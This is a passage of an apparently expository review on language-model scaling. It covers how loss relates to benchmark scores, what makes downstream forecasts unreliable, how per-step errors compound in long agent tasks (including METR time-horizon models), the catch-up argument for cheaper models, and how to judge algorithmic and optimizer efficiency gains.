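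Some plateaus also remain when the metric changes. Du and colleagues tracked models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters as they trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Scores on MMLU, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and two Chinese counterparts stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. On MMLU, the probability of the right option, a continuous measure, was flat over the same stretch. The rise was gradual, so the curve has a kink at about 2.2 rather than a jump. That value depends on the team's text and tokenizer, so it is not a threshold for other models.

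A continuous metric can even improve when the model has made no progress on the task. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that picks one option at random with full confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. Moving from the first behavior to the second halves the score without the model learning anything about the subject. Du's team saw the Brier score improve while accuracy was still at chance, and warned that such an improvement does not always mean the model has got better at the task.

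Chance differences between training runs are another source of jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition with different random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the order of its data. On longer sums than those in training, the results formed separate clusters, even under a continuous metric (the largest loss on any token of the answer). Most scaling charts have only one run per model size, so a jump may just mark the first size at which a run happened to land in the successful cluster.

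*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, takes a middle position. Continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others, and an ability that appears abruptly in single runs can still spread gradually across many runs. The 2026 text on deep learning theory likewise treats emergence as something to check case by case, by changing the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions, and by looking for a mechanism inside the model. Neither slogan from 2022 and 2023 holds in general. A jump in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside a model, and task performance can still change unexpectedly when the loss falls smoothly.

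### Wrong options on multiple-choice tests

The usual way of scoring a multiple-choice question counts the most probable option as the model's answer, so the score depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects predictions. They calculated how closely various quantities tracked training compute on each question, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks.

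On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to cover only the available options reduced that share to about 40 percent. Scoring each answer as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

| Model | Right option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Loss on right option (nats) | Score |
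|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1 |

The loss on the right option falls at every step, but the answer is scored right, then wrong, then right again. The probabilities in the first two rows add up to much less than 1 because the model also gives some probability to tokens that are not options. Larger models usually give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, presumably because they are better at predicting what an answer should look like. Even with a probability of 0.4, the right option ranks first if three wrong options have 0.2 each, but second if one of them has 0.6.

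Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them had a probability comparable to or higher than the right answer's, so the effects do not cancel out. Using the Brier score did not restore the link with compute either, which qualifies the 2023 argument for continuous metrics. A reliable forecast would have to track the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some sign that this is possible, but at any given probability for the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

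### Eighteen tasks out of 46

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether the scores formed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. The scores formed a straight line on 18 tasks, or 39 percent. The other 28 tasks fell into five categories.

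| Category | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then rises along an S-shaped curve |

Scores also rise on the noisy and breakthrough tasks, though a straight line through the small models' scores would not forecast them well, so it is a misreading to take the 39 percent as the share of tasks on which scaling helps. Some of the irregularity may come from the tests. On a 100-question test, a model whose true accuracy is 50 percent can easily score between 40 and 60. A task on which every tested model is guessing will also show no trend, whether or not larger models would do better.

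The choice of text for measuring the loss could change which training data looked better. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a description, models trained on the web collection C4 and models trained on another collection, RedPajama, followed the same curve when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed far better at a given loss. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes more code, which lowers the loss on code without helping much with everyday descriptions. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, RedPajama led with one choice of text and C4 with the other.

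The test setup mattered too. The team compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that had used ten of the same tasks, and three tasks showed different trends in the two projects. On CommonsenseQA, the scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the other project, which used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to appear. MMLU scores rose in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and noise. The team excluded another of the ten tasks, SIQA, because one version of the testing software had the wrong answers marked as correct.

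This evidence comes from two projects, and Lourie and colleagues present their conclusion as one about current practice that might change with better methods. Still, the evidence is enough to show that a clean trend on one task in one setup doesn't guarantee a clean trend on another task or in another setup.

### When equal loss means equal ability

The evidence looks much better for a narrower claim, that models trained on the same text and reaching the same loss have about the same abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They used the loss on the right answers to benchmark questions as their measure of ability. Under a fixed set of training text, this test loss followed the loss on general text closely:

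L_test ≈ K · (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

Each E is the floor for one kind of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training text moved the curve a long way, changing the tokenizer or architecture moved it only a little, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens. Mamba's design is quite different from that of Llama, which is a transformer. General text means five collections of mostly web text.

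| Training text | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on five benchmarks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 (web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 (web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
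| The Pile (mixed sources) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The two Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their losses on MMLU are 2.24 and 5.33, respectively. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do worse on the benchmarks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages. The two model designs perform fairly similarly when trained on the same kind of text.

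These results cover the steps up to the loss on the right answer, but not the comparison with wrong options, where predictability dropped in Schaeffer's study. A Mamba model in the study never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss there followed the curve as well as on any other test. Du's team did measure how loss relates to actual scores. Models of different sizes, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and architecture, lay on the same curve of score against loss. The correlation between loss and score was stronger than −0.99 on HellaSwag and the trivia questions of TriviaQA. It was about −0.9 on MMLU, where scores stay flat over a long range of loss.

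The rule also seems to hold under some changes in how a model reuses its text. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, on repeated text, and on a mixture of fresh text and paraphrases written by another model. All the models fell on one curve of benchmark performance against loss. The team concluded that loss is enough to predict ability in any training setting, which goes further than the evidence. All the text came from a single corpus, and the paraphrases came from the same documents. The models were also too small to do much better than chance on GSM8K and similar tests, so for those the team measured the loss on the right answers. For the easier benchmarks, the team plotted average accuracy, which can hide irregular behaviour on single tasks.

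In their 2026 study of small models, Lourie and colleagues call this rule the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it, even though Lourie's earlier work produced the 39 percent figure. The two findings are compatible. Under the correspondence, two models with equal loss have equal scores, whatever the shape of the curve linking loss to score. The 39 percent figure concerns forecasting that shape from weaker models. Scores on a task can stay at chance until the loss falls to 2.2 and still fit the correspondence, as long as every model trained on that text starts to improve at that loss.

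The curve does not transfer well to models built differently. Hu and colleagues fitted curves of accuracy against loss to one suite of models, then applied them to models with different training text, sizes and architectures. The prediction errors were about four times as large as for new runs from the original suite. This is one reason loss is a poor basis for comparing models from different developers.

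### Lower loss and a worse fine-tuned model

Most models are trained further before anyone uses them, and the model with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of one setting, weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each training step, and developers commonly set it to 0.1. The team then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of a task) and compared the results. The table shows the best value tested for each purpose, with the last column based on six sets of reasoning problems.

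| Models | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last group, the model trained with the standard setting of 0.1 had the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609 nats. The models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.621 and 2.706 but did noticeably better after fine-tuning, so a developer who chose by loss alone would have picked the weakest of the three.

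The team offers some possible reasons. A simple classifier could more easily identify the topic or mood of a text from the internal representations of models with stronger weight decay. These models also overfitted the training text less. Either difference might make a model easier to adapt, but the experiments do not show which matters, if either does.

This is an exception, since lower loss generally went with better results after fine-tuning, and no group had more than ten models. Han and colleagues say that in very large models with long training runs, the benefit of a markedly lower loss may outweigh the reduced adaptability. The result doesn't contradict the finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that weight decay made no difference to their curves, because they tried only values of 0.033 and 0.1, both at the low end of Han's range, and did not fine-tune their models.

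### What has to stay fixed

A lower loss is good evidence of greater ability if the models were trained on the same mixture of text and their losses were measured on the same held-out text, in a unit such as bits per byte if the tokenizers differ. This holds even if the models differ considerably in size, training length and even architecture. If the training text has changed, only testing the model on the tasks themselves can show whether it has improved, which matters because filtering training data is one of the main ways developers try to improve models.

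Some unusual training methods call for the same caution. Mayilvahanan et al. suspected that sharing one embedding matrix between a model's input and output layers shifts the curve. They also cite work in which accuracy changed with perplexity at a different rate for models that gained layers during training. If the models will be trained further, they all need the same further training and need to be compared after it.

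The tests must also use the same prompts, number of options and metric. Even then, the loss shows the direction of a change in ability better than its size. Cutting the loss by 0.05 nats on each token of a ten-token answer multiplies exact match by about 1.65. Depending on where it starts, a model might go from 35 to 57 percent or from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and only the first change would be visible on a chart.

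## Whether diminishing returns in loss mean diminishing returns in usefulness

As a loss curve flattens, each further increase in compute reduces loss by less. Readers who conclude from this that more scaling is hardly worth paying for are assuming that usefulness rises in proportion to the fall in loss. That assumption is probably false for long tasks, because a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step can finish much longer ones. There is little direct evidence on whether the gain justifies the cost.

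### How small gains in accuracy compound

If a model gets each step right with independent probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is p^n, as with the ten-token answers. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can finish at that rate:

n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
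|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising accuracy per step from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, and raising it from 0.995 to 0.999 multiplies that length by five. The first gain is half a percentage point and the second is even smaller, so a chart of accuracy per step would show a curve flattening out just below 100 percent. Task length is inversely proportional to −ln p, where p is the accuracy per step. When p is close to 1, −ln p is almost the same as the error rate, 1 − p, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

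Compounding does not remove diminishing returns to compute. If the error rate fell at the same exponent as the reducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla formula, 0.178, each halving of it, and so each doubling of task length, would take about 49 times as much compute. The argument from compounding also fails if the error rate has a floor. If one step in a thousand goes wrong for a reason that scaling cannot fix, the model will finish tasks longer than 693 steps less than half the time, however much it is scaled.

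### A test of long execution

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made the compounding argument and tested how well models carry out long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures came from errors in carrying out the steps.

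The team tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first step. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 0.99, it would have had about a 50 percent chance of getting through 69. Larger models lasted for more turns, and the gains did not seem to shrink with size, although at most four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law. A one-step test would have missed most of the difference between larger and smaller models.

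Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length was part of the cause. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. A history full of mistakes makes another mistake a more likely continuation. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly but still made more mistakes after seeing errors.

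So the steps are not independent, but this effect cannot explain why the runs ended so early. The team counted a task as failed at the first mistake, so the history before that point contained no mistakes to copy. The effect matters more when an agent can notice and repair errors, because each error makes the next steps less reliable.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Their context also excluded their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of past answers. Removing the earlier history also helped the models that did not reason.

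In another test, the reasoning models received all the words at once, and the team measured the largest number of words each could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. The results were 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, 80 percent success requires an accuracy per step of 0.998 over 120 steps and 0.9999 over 2,176 steps. A gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would therefore account for an 18-fold difference in length. The task is still artificial, since numbers can be added in any order and real projects offer many possible actions at each step. Success here is therefore necessary for long practical work but does not guarantee it.

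### Half-lives for AI agents

METR's measurements come closer to practical work. The organisation compared AI agents with skilled people on 170 tasks, mainly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and estimated each agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work. If t is the length of the task and h is the 50 percent horizon, then

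success rate = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's formula, the 50 percent horizon works like a radioactive half-life. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a task has a 25 percent chance of finishing one twice as long. The formula puts the 80 percent horizon at about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon at about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's formula predicts 19 minutes for the latter, which is within the margin of error.

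However, a long task need not be a chain of short ones. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. In the simplest version, the success rate is h/(h + t), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This puts Claude's 80 percent horizon at just under 15 minutes. On this view, a longer horizon means that the agent can handle harder problems, and it need not come from compounding.

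Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying when things fail. It adds a constant, k, to Ord's formula:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A value of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6, and a value of about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the constant rate was probably wrong. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour.

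| Value of k | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 93% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 84% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.37 (people) | 74% | 50% | 31% | 20% |

With k at 0.6, the agent does better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts and worse on short ones. Its 99 percent horizon would be about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under the half-life model. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99 percent horizons about 20 times as long. We can therefore infer little from a 50 percent horizon about how long a task an agent can complete with the high reliability that many uses require.

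The curves also cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours. The agent then succeeds on about 55 percent of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that matched this result would give about 9 percent success on four-hour tasks, but the mixture gives 25 percent, because the agent still completes half of the easy ones. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

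Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve that seems to show a falling failure rate is also compatible with a constant or rising rate within each task, if tasks differ in the right way. Running each task twice gives more information. If the rate is constant within tasks, and difficulty per minute varies in the same way at every length, an agent should succeed on both runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task. Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data and found no evidence of falling rates. The five strongest models in the older of two data releases succeeded on both runs often enough to suggest that the rate rises.

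That reading assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, and Zhao's experiments show that this assumption can be wrong. In the first, Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. For gpt-oss-20b, lengthening the task from 48 to 96 steps lowered the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b.

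These results come from two open models on one artificial task, but they show why forecasts for long tasks can be too optimistic when they are based on accuracy on short ones. Lower error rates let a model finish longer tasks, but the simple formula does not reliably predict how much longer.

### The argument that cheaper models catch up

If ability depends on differences in loss, heavy spending buys only a temporary lead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold a year. Both follow a Chinchilla-type law:

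L = 1.7 + 1,070 / C^0.155

Cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, and better algorithms multiply the value of that compute by 2.8. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. With C₀ as the starting compute, 10^20 FLOP, the gap in loss after t years is

1,070 × [(C₀ × 3.92^t)^−0.155 − (C₀ × 14^t)^−0.155]

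The gap first widens because the leader has more compute, then narrows because both losses approach the same floor. The table's values come from the formula, and its last column is the small developer's reducible loss divided by the leader's.

| Years | Leader's budget | Gap in loss (nats) | Ratio of reducible losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
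| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 19 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years, though with the shallower exponent of the 2020 law it would peak after nearly a decade. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even exponentially larger budgets will eventually bring little advantage in ability, and that access to powerful models will spread widely.

They assume that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls, but this does not tell us how much they improve. If the error rate per step were proportional to the reducible loss, the last column would also show how much longer the leader's tasks could be. The leader would complete tasks about 7 times as long after ten years and 19 times as long after fifteen, even as the gap in loss shrank. No one has shown that errors follow reducible loss so closely, and an error floor would stop the divergence. But the example shows that a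 shrinking gap in loss does not by itself imply a shrinking gap in ability.

The paper does consider tasks with several steps, by raising a fitted MMLU score to the power of the number of steps. The leader's advantage then lasts longer, though its peak is lower. This result depends heavily on the fitted curve, which levels off at 80 percent because no model in the data had scored higher. With that ceiling, the success rate on a five-question task cannot exceed 33 percent at any scale. The team acknowledges that a higher ceiling would change the result.

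Another of its arguments uses Barnett's ideal judge, who has to tell which of two models predicts human writing better. The judge needs more text as the losses get closer, but even the 0.03-nat gap in the last row takes only about 80 tokens, or a short paragraph, to detect with 95 percent confidence. The models would therefore still be easy to tell apart over a long document.

Gundlach's team lists further exceptions. A small advantage can decide a contest between agents. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data also change what models learn, so the scaling law may no longer describe the gap between models.

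The observed gaps partly support the argument. Using a public leaderboard, the team compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. By May 2025, when the data end, the difference on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had narrowed greatly. However, MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, so the scores of strong models bunch together near the top, and a model that is cheap to use may have been expensive to train. When the team instead grouped models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, but the evidence was inconclusive. GPT-5 later scored five times as high as its nearest rival on the adding task, which is a reason for caution. But that comparison was between leading developers, so it doesn't show whether developers with smaller budgets catch up.

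### The value of longer tasks

The economic case for scaling is compatible with diminishing returns in ability. In his 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He also claimed that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows "super-exponentially", and concluded that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. The essay gives no data for the claim about value.

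Altman's conclusion depends on the claim that value grows super-exponentially with intelligence. Suppose each unit of intelligence requires ten times the resources of the previous one. If each unit also doubles the value, value grows exponentially with intelligence but still lags far behind resources. If each unit multiplies value by ten, the two keep pace. Under super-exponential growth, the multiplier itself rises. For example, if successive units multiply value by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, value has grown about two million times after six units, while the resources required have grown a million times. After only five units, though, value has grown less than resources, so the next investment may not pay off even if Altman is right about the long run.

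Toby Ord argues in "The Scaling Paradox" that loss responds poorly to compute, but he agrees that value may respond much better. In his essay for Forethought, he points out that if financial returns grew more than proportionally to resources, each extra dollar would earn more than the last. That would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. He also notes that a system able to replace much human labour could justify enormous costs.

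In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), commenter Ben West observed that if human time has a constant hourly price, an agent that can do a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. That gain would not offset more than a doubling of cost, but West considered the assumption implausibly simple. This calculation also leaves out how often people use the model. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every task the model performs. If a new model cost $4.8 billion more to train and earned $10 more per task after running costs, it would recover the extra training cost after 480 million tasks.

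Reliability may also create thresholds in value. *Agent economics: a BOTEC on feasibility* combines Ord's half-life with the cost of running agents in a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, but an agent's cost per success rises faster because longer tasks take more attempts. If an attempt costs a tenth as much as a person and checking is free, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to 3.3 half-lives long. Doubling the half-life would extend that limit as much as cutting the running cost by another factor of ten, to 6.6 of the original half-lives. A modest gain in reliability could therefore make a whole class of work profitable. The threshold is less sharp if failure rates fall with length. With k at 0.6, for example, the limit of 3.3 half-lives would become 7.4 times the 50 percent horizon.

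West asked whether anyone had evidence of how a model's value changes with its abilities, and no one in the discussion offered a direct measurement. The closest evidence was an OpenAI graph in which compute and revenue rise together. But Ord suspected that growing revenue was paying for the compute, and if so, the graph is weak evidence of what the extra compute is worth.

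## Constant-factor gains and changes of slope

Developers can also lower a model's loss without using more compute, by improving the training recipe. The new recipe gives a second curve on the scaling plot. If the two curves have the same slope, the new recipe saves the same fraction of compute at every budget, and if the new curve is steeper, that fraction grows with the budget. Readers misjudge both kinds of improvement, often because they look at the vertical distance between the curves.

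### Shifts and tilts

Write the reducible loss of the old recipe as

R = A · C^(−γ)

where A is a constant and γ is the exponent. Suppose the new method reaches with compute C the loss that the old one reaches with kC. The factor k is the compute multiplier. Replacing C with kC gives

R = A · (kC)^(−γ) = k^(−γ) · A · C^(−γ)

On log-log axes with the irreducible loss subtracted, a k-fold gain in compute efficiency moves the line sideways by a factor of k without changing its slope, −γ. At any given compute, the reducible loss is k^(−γ) times what it was. If γ is 0.15, close to the value implied by the published Chinchilla constants, a threefold gain multiplies reducible loss by 3^(−0.15) ≈ 0.85, a reduction of only about 15 percent.

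A change in γ tilts the line instead. Let C₁ be the compute at which the old and new lines meet. Raising γ from 0.15 to 0.16 multiplies reducible loss by (C/C₁)^(−0.01), so it matches the threefold multiplier when

(C/C₁)^0.01 = 3^0.15, or C/C₁ = 3^15 ≈ 14 million

That is about seven orders of magnitude beyond the meeting point. We can also describe the tilt as a multiplier that grows with compute, k = (C/C₁)^(1/15).

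| Compute, relative to C₁ | Threefold multiplier: cut in reducible loss | γ = 0.16: cut in reducible loss | Multiplier equivalent to the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 15% | 4.5% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 10 million | 15% | 15% | 2.9 |
| 10 billion | 15% | 21% | 4.6 |

A larger change in slope would overtake the threefold compute multiplier much sooner. If γ rose from 0.15 to 0.20, compute would have to grow only 27-fold (3^3) from the point where the steeper curve meets the original. The location of that point matters as much as the size of the change. Two formulas with the same A, and with compute in FLOP, meet at 1 FLOP. By 10^24 FLOP, a difference of 0.01 between their exponents would be worth a compute multiplier of 40. Comparing exponents alone therefore can't show which method is better at a given budget, or by how much.

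### Judging by the vertical gap

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 nats under the refitted formula. A threefold compute multiplier would lower it by about 0.02 nats, or 1.2 percent of the total loss, and on most charts the two curves would almost touch. Yet a developer using the old method would have to triple the training compute to get the same result. A reader can find the multiplier by moving horizontally from a point on the new curve to the old curve and dividing the second compute value by the first.

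Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the same warning in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, using total loss. With an exponent as low as 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a roughly 40 percent change in compute (0.02 divided by 0.05).

This conversion also magnifies errors. At Chinchilla's scale, an error of 0.01 nats in one measured loss changes the apparent multiplier by a factor of about 1.45. Many claimed improvements are no bigger than that. Smaller models have more reducible loss, so the same error changes their multipliers less, but a multiplier from a single pair of runs is still suspect.

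### The value of a constant factor

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord argues that algorithmic progress does not improve how AI quality scales with resources. He writes that if higher quality required exponentially more compute before a year of such progress, it still does afterwards, only with a lower constant factor. He adds that computer scientists would not be impressed by someone who kept lowering the constant factor of an exponential-time algorithm.

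Constant factors matter in training because budgets are finite. Computer scientists ignore them where problems can grow until a faster-growing term outweighs any constant. A threefold efficiency gain cuts the cost of a $300 million run to $100 million, and the same ratio applies at every budget. Such gains can also accumulate. Ten improvements of 1.4 times each would multiply to 29, which at γ = 0.15 would cut reducible loss by 40 percent.

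In practice, the gains from separate improvements may not multiply. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions and measured the extra compute it needed to reach a fixed loss. Moving the normalization layers back to their older position increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, an older way of encoding word order by 1.44, and an older activation function by 1.17. Learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5 percent. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 gave 3.55, but undoing all four together increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33 when the team compared fitted curves, or 2.7 when it compared individual runs.

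The team's explanation is that an old part may work worse in a modern design than in its original one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. If so, testing parts one at a time overstates what each contributed. A reader who multiplies the speedups from a list of papers will probably overestimate the total.

### False changes of slope

A small change in slope is hard to detect over a short range of compute. Suppose two methods both have an exponent of 0.15, and a team tests them over a hundredfold range. If poor tuning leaves the old method's largest run with 5 percent too much reducible loss, a line through that method's smallest and largest runs has an exponent of 0.139. The new method then seems to scale better, although the two scale identically. A real improvement of 0.01 in the exponent would lower the largest run's reducible loss by only 4.5 percent, so the team could not distinguish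 it from the tuning error.

Tuning errors are especially likely to alter a slope because they often change with model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie et al.) tested random settings on models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A team that tries only a few settings at each size will tend to leave its smallest models furthest from their best, so its curve will look too steep. In the paper's experiments, the scaling law could not be seen with 4 settings per size and became accurate only with 256. If a team instead tunes a small model and reuses the settings on larger ones that need different values, the larger models do worse than they should and the curve looks too flat.

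Fitting every constant separately for each method can also create false differences. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to models trained with different optimizers. The table shows two of the fits.

| Optimizer | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data | Floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
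| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 |

The fitted constants are too uncertain to settle how AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, and Muon, a newer one, compare at scale. AdamW has the higher exponents, which suggests that it gains more from scale, but its loss floor is also higher, so the same formulas predict that Muon eventually reaches a lower loss. When the team left out one run at a time and refitted, AdamW's constant A came out at 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612. The constants can change together and leave the curve almost the same near the data.

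The difference between two fitted curves is

L_new − L_old = (E_new − E_old) + (R_new − R_old)

Both reducible losses shrink toward zero as compute grows, so only the difference between the floors remains far beyond the data. Lourie's team points out that comparing methods by distant extrapolation therefore means comparing unstable estimates of the two floors.

### Optimizers

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the whole update at once, which lets a model learn more from each step. Several groups had reported that new optimizers were up to twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers and traced much of this advantage to weak baselines. Many studies had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. For a model of 100 million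 parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made that baseline up to twice as fast.

None of the competing optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The advantage of the matrix-based optimizers shrank with model size, from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A straightforward extrapolation suggests that it would disappear in models not much larger than that.

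Qiu's team suspected that the larger models had the wrong settings. The team derived rules for changing the learning rate and weight decay as a model gets wider or deeper, then trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4 times over AdamW at every size. When the team left the settings unchanged as models grew, the advantage quickly vanished. When it scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's advantage fell below 1.1 times at the largest size.

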